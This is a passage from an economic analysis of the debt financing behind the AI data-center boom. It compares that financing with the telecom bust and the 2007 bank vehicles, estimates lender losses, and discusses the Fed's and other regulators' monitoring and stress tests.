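The companies still need investors' money to keep building at the current pace. Morgan Stanley projects that AI infrastructure will require nearly $3 trillion of investment worldwide through 2028, about half of it from outside financing (cited in Gomes, *The Fed doesn't know who's financing the $3 trillion AI boom*, 2026). The Bank of England estimates that hyperscalers' AI-related bond issuance will more than double in 2026, to over $305 billion (reported in Morningstar, *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat*, 2026).

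That is about 8% of investment-grade corporate issuance by the Bank's count, far below the Fed's 31%. The two figures are compatible because the Fed counted both the hyperscalers and other borrowers for advanced computing, and compared them only with nonfinancial companies. The Bank's percentage implies a market of about $3.8 trillion, which probably includes banks' bonds and bonds from many countries. By either measure, the hyperscalers would have to build less if they stopped borrowing.

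### The telecom boom of the late 1990s

Barr's comparison with the telecom boom fits the pace of investment well. The Fed based its finding that the AI boom may soon overtake the telecom boom on the cash companies spent on capital investment, according to *美联储重磅报告* by the Chinese financial news service 财联社 (2026).

Supplier financing is an even closer match. By autumn 2000, Lucent, then the largest American maker of telecom equipment, had promised its customers about $8 billion in loans and guarantees, roughly 25% of its yearly revenue. One customer, Winstar, a young company that sold wireless internet connections to offices, went bankrupt in April 2001 after Lucent refused to lend it more. Nvidia's $118 billion in guarantees is also about 25% of its yearly revenue at the latest quarter's rate.

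But Lucent's promises equaled several years of its profits, while Nvidia's equal less than half a year of its operating income. Lucent lost about $16 billion in fiscal 2001 and never regained its position. Nvidia could pay out on every guarantee and survive, unless its sales collapsed for a long time.

The telecom and AI booms differ most in who borrowed. Many telecom borrowers were young companies with no other business to repay their loans from. Global Crossing, which laid undersea cables, went bankrupt in January 2002 with about $12 billion of debt. WorldCom, a larger and older company that had fraudulently hidden its costs, followed that July in what was then the largest US bankruptcy. In the AI boom, investment-grade technology companies have issued most of the debt for advanced computing, 第一财经 reports. The telecom comparison best fits AI labs, small cloud companies and developers, nearly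 all of which are outside the Fed's count. It partly fits Oracle.

AI chips also lose their value faster than fiber. Telecom companies buried far more fiber than anyone needed, and most of it carried no traffic for years. Because glass fiber lasts for decades, new owners could later buy it cheaply and put it to use. AI chips are busy today, unlike most of that fiber, but they would be worth little after five years in an empty building. Lenders to a failed data center therefore can't wait for demand to return unless their loan covers only the building and the power supply.

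Investors lost heavily in the telecom bust, which came as other technology shares were collapsing. The resulting recession was mild, though, and no large American bank failed. Unemployment rose from about 4% to a little over 6%. A close repeat would hurt bondholders and construction and technology workers, but it would not be a financial crisis.

The Fed responded to that bust by cutting its main interest rate from 6.5% to 1.75% during 2001. It may not be able to act as quickly next time. *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact* (Rugaber, 2026) reports that American inflation accelerated in October 2026 and that many Fed officials partly blame the construction of data centers. Several have signaled support for raising rates further. If AI investment collapsed, that source of inflation would fade, but high energy prices might not.

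### What the lenders could lose

The stronger companies can probably pay, so credit losses would begin with Oracle's landlords and with borrowers outside the seven. Oracle's share can be roughly estimated from the earlier lease example, in which $15 billion of rent supported a $7.3 billion loan. At the same ratio, developers could borrow about $127 billion against Oracle's $260 billion of rent. If Oracle failed after all the buildings had opened, and new tenants paid 60% of the old rent, lenders would recover three-quarters of what they were owed and lose about $32 billion.

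Oracle also owed over $100 billion on its own debt in late 2025. If those creditors recovered half of that, they would lose about another $50 billion. The failure of Oracle, the weakest hyperscaler, might therefore cost lenders around $80 billion, before any losses on loans to AI labs and small cloud companies.

The largest banks could bear a loss of this size even if it all fell on them. The Federal Reserve's *Leverage in the Financial Sector*, a chapter of its May report, found that banks' tangible common equity had risen relative to their tangible assets. Tangible common equity is shareholders' money minus items, such as goodwill, that can't absorb losses. According to 第一财经, the Fed found in November that banks' regulatory capital was still close to its historical high.

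Banks are also vulnerable because they still hold fixed-rate bonds and loans worth less than they paid, and these lose more value when long-term interest rates rise. Banks can usually ignore such losses if they hold the assets until repayment. But in March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank had to sell bonds at a loss when its depositors left, and it failed within days. A slump in AI would be more dangerous for banks if it came with higher rates, but long-term rates fall in most slumps, which would help.

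Banks in the euro area seem well protected too. The ECB thinks that they have enough capital, cash and profits to absorb shocks.

The claim about thin capital fits hedge funds and data center vehicles better than it fits banks, with life insurers in between. Meta's Louisiana vehicle has equity of only about 8%, and some hedge funds have far less behind their trades. A long-term lender with little debt can lose a lot without having to sell anything, so total losses matter less than how many of the investors taking them have short-term debt.

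### The bank vehicles of 2007

The 2008 financial crisis grew out of losses that were fairly small compared with the damage they caused. In 2007, Americans owed about $1.3 trillion on subprime mortgages (home loans to people with weak credit). That is close to the more than $1.1 trillion of public debt for advanced computing in October 2026, so the size of the AI debt is not reassuring. Subprime losses turned into a crisis because of how banks and other investors had financed the mortgages.

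Many banks had set up structured investment vehicles to hold mortgage bonds and other assets off their balance sheets. The vehicles raised money by selling debt, much of which fell due within weeks or months. When investors began to doubt the mortgage bonds in August 2007, they stopped buying new debt, and the vehicles could not repay the debt that was due. The American market for short-term debt backed by such assets, which similar bank-sponsored vehicles also used, shrank from about $1.2 trillion to about $800 billion by the end of the year.

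| | Bank vehicles in 2007 | Data center vehicles now |
|---|---|---|
| Main assets | Mortgage bonds and other loans | Buildings, power systems and sometimes chips |
| Funding | Largely debt due within months | Construction loans of a few years, then long-term bonds |
| Capital | About 7% of assets | About 8% at Meta's Louisiana campus, more at many others |
| Sponsor or tenant | Banks with little capital | Technology companies, mostly with large profits |
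| Promised support | Sometimes partial credit lines | Leases and guarantees |

As in 2007, the vehicles have little capital, and equity of 7% or 8% can't absorb much of a loss. But Meta's Louisiana bonds run until 2049, so the lenders can't demand their money back just because they become nervous, and would have to wait to see whether Meta paid. A construction loan is riskier because the developer must refinance it within a few years, but a run like that of 2007 would require many vehicles to need refinancing in the same months.

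Short-term funding has moved to the investors who own the bonds, such as hedge funds that borrow overnight and bond funds whose clients can withdraw their money on any day. A scare may force a leveraged fund to sell a 2049 bond at once, while a pension fund may not sell at all. Nobody has published a breakdown of ownership that would show how common each case is.

A rescue by the sponsor would also have different effects in the two periods. Citigroup took on $49 billion of assets it had no obligation to support, and HSBC took on about $45 billion from its own vehicles. Both did so partly to protect their reputations with investors. Citigroup ended 2007 with about $114 billion of shareholders' equity against $2.2 trillion of assets, so any large loss on the new assets weakened a bank that many others depended on.

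A hyperscaler may have similar reasons to help. Meta could renew its Louisiana lease even if it did not need the space, because leaving would anger the bond investors it wants to borrow from again. Nvidia could lend to a struggling customer to keep its chips in use. Such support would raise the companies' losses above what their contracts require, but it would protect the lenders. Unlike the voluntary rescues of 2007, which brought losses into the banking system, it would mostly keep losses out, because technology companies like Meta do not take deposits.

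Lichtenberg compares the ECB economists' list of similarities between the AI boom and the 2008 crisis with the findings of the official American inquiry, which blamed the crisis on "excessive borrowing, risky investments, and lack of transparency." The AI boom has all three to some degree. The ECB's list is a good guide to how companies could hide or underestimate losses, but it is much less useful for judging how fast lenders could withdraw, which decided the outcome in 2008.

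Governments may also be less able to help than they were in 2008, when the United States lent to banks and bought shares in them while investors rushed to buy its bonds. The Bank of England warned that rising public debt around the world was reducing governments' capacity to respond to future shocks. If investors were already worried about government debt, a large rescue might push up interest rates.

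A slump in AI could thus lead to a repeat of 2008 only if leveraged owners held a large part of the debt, or if the slump coincided with trouble in government bonds or energy. Both conditions are plausible, but the $3 trillion figure is not evidence of either.

### What supervisors can see

Large American banks report each of their large corporate loans to the Fed, which is probably how its staff estimated the banks' exposure at close to $1 trillion. Hedge funds and private credit managers send confidential reports to the SEC, insurers list their investments for state regulators, and BDCs publish their loans every quarter.

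These records are hard to combine. Suppose a bank lends to a private credit fund, the fund lends to a data center vehicle, and an insurer buys some of the vehicle's debt. The Fed can see the bank's loan and a state regulator can see the insurer's bond, but the records may not show that both depend on the same tenant. If that tenant is an AI lab that doesn't publish accounts, even a regulator who traced the whole chain might not know how likely the lab was to pay.

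Joao Gomes, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, argued in August that the Fed needs to learn where the borrowing is, when loans fall due and who would ultimately take the losses. He also called for better models of how losses would spread if AI revenue disappointed. The $3 trillion in the title of his piece is Morgan Stanley's projection of investment, and its similarity to the Fed's later count of commitments is a coincidence.

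Gomes blamed the gap partly on the Fed's priorities. Congress created the Fed after repeated banking panics, but its models now focus on inflation and employment, and use interest rates on risky debt mainly to help forecast those two. In research with Sergey Sarkisyan, he found that the extra interest companies pay to borrow contains useful information that inflation and output data don't. He thinks financial stability should rank equally with the Fed's other goals, and sometimes above them.

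Gomes did not want the Fed to raise interest rates to cool the boom, fearing that this could stop investments that would never come back. In the 1990s, the Fed's chairman, Alan Greenspan, largely resisted raising rates as unemployment fell, and productivity grew quickly without much inflation. Someone less confident about AI could answer that the same low rates helped finance the telecom companies that later failed. Either way, better information would let supervisors act on risky lending without making every loan more expensive.

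The Fed's November report addressed part of his complaint, but it omitted how much of the riskier debt each kind of investor holds and how much of that they bought with borrowed money. Those figures would best show whether a bust would resemble the telecom bust or the 2008 financial crisis. The next edition is due in spring 2027, and commitments can grow by hundreds of billions of dollars between editions.

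### Stress tests and scenarios

Each year the Fed tests whether large banks could survive a severe recession. Its staff choose a path for unemployment, property prices, share prices and interest rates, then estimate each bank's losses and income. In the 2025 scenario, unemployment rose to 10% and commercial property prices fell by 30%. The 22 banks tested would have lost more than $550 billion in total, and all would have stayed above the minimum capital requirement.

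The severe example in the previous section gave a loss of $75 billion on the banks' AI exposure, about a seventh of the losses in the 2025 test. The two would partly overlap, because a deep recession would cause some AI borrowers to default. If the whole $75 billion were added to the test losses, the total would be much larger, but the banks as a group could probably absorb it. A single bank with unusually large loans to data centers could still get into trouble.

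The standard test is also a poor model of an AI slump. It covers only banks, and it treats commercial property as one broad category, although data centers could lose half their value while warehouses and flats held theirs. In 2025, the Fed also ran a separate exercise that assumed severe strain on lenders outside the banking system and the failure of five large hedge funds. The large banks withstood this too. The exercise did not count toward their capital requirements, but it was closer to the kind of trouble Barr described.

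The Fed's new work on AI has a different purpose. According to Stan (2026), in *Kevin Warsh says Fed staff are modelling AI from boom to slowdown*, the staff have three scenarios:

- AI raises productivity, workers share the gains, and the economy stays close to full employment.
- Growth is still above average, but AI replaces workers faster than they find new jobs.
- AI disappoints investors, share prices fall, and the economy slows. It later recovers without the hoped-for productivity gains.

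Warsh called these illustrations, not forecasts. The third is the most relevant to the commitments, but he described the harm as coming through lower share prices and weaker spending. He did not mention tenants who stop paying rent or guarantees that fall due. A model with only those two effects would produce something like the recession of 2001. To find out whether an AI slump could be worse, the staff would have to add the lenders and what they owe one another, and Gomes says the Fed lacks that information.

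Rugaber notes that Warsh spent more time on AI's dangers than in his earlier speeches, which stressed its benefits. This is some evidence against the claim that supervisors will notice too late. In 2007, few officials had studied the banks' vehicles before the vehicles began to fail. By late 2026, the Fed, the ECB and the Bank of England had publicly described the risks of AI financing while demand was still strong.

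The Bank of England has gone furthest in examining non-bank lenders. In December 2025 it began an exercise in which banks, private credit managers and other investors each work out how they would respond to the same severe downturn. The Bank then checks whether their plans are compatible. For example, if ten funds all expect to raise cash by selling loans, it can ask who would buy them. The exercise therefore tests how firms would behave, which an ordinary bank stress test has to assume. It covers private markets in general, and data centers are only one part of it.

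The Fed may also lack the power to fix a problem it notices. It can require a bank to hold more capital, but it can't tell a private credit fund to borrow less or forbid Nvidia to guarantee a lease. The ECB argues that Europe's rules for funds and other non-bank lenders should take account of risks to the whole financial system, as bank rules do. Most of these rules now protect a fund's own investors, but a fund can treat its investors fairly and still push down prices for everyone else when it sells assets.

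American companies may soon be allowed to publish full accounts every six months instead of every quarter, a change that SEC chairman Paul Atkins backed in September 2025. This would save them some work, and many European companies already do it, but the commitments have been growing fast enough that a three-month delay matters. On a half-yearly schedule, Nvidia could have waited until early 2027 to report the $111 billion increase in supply commitments that it announced in November.
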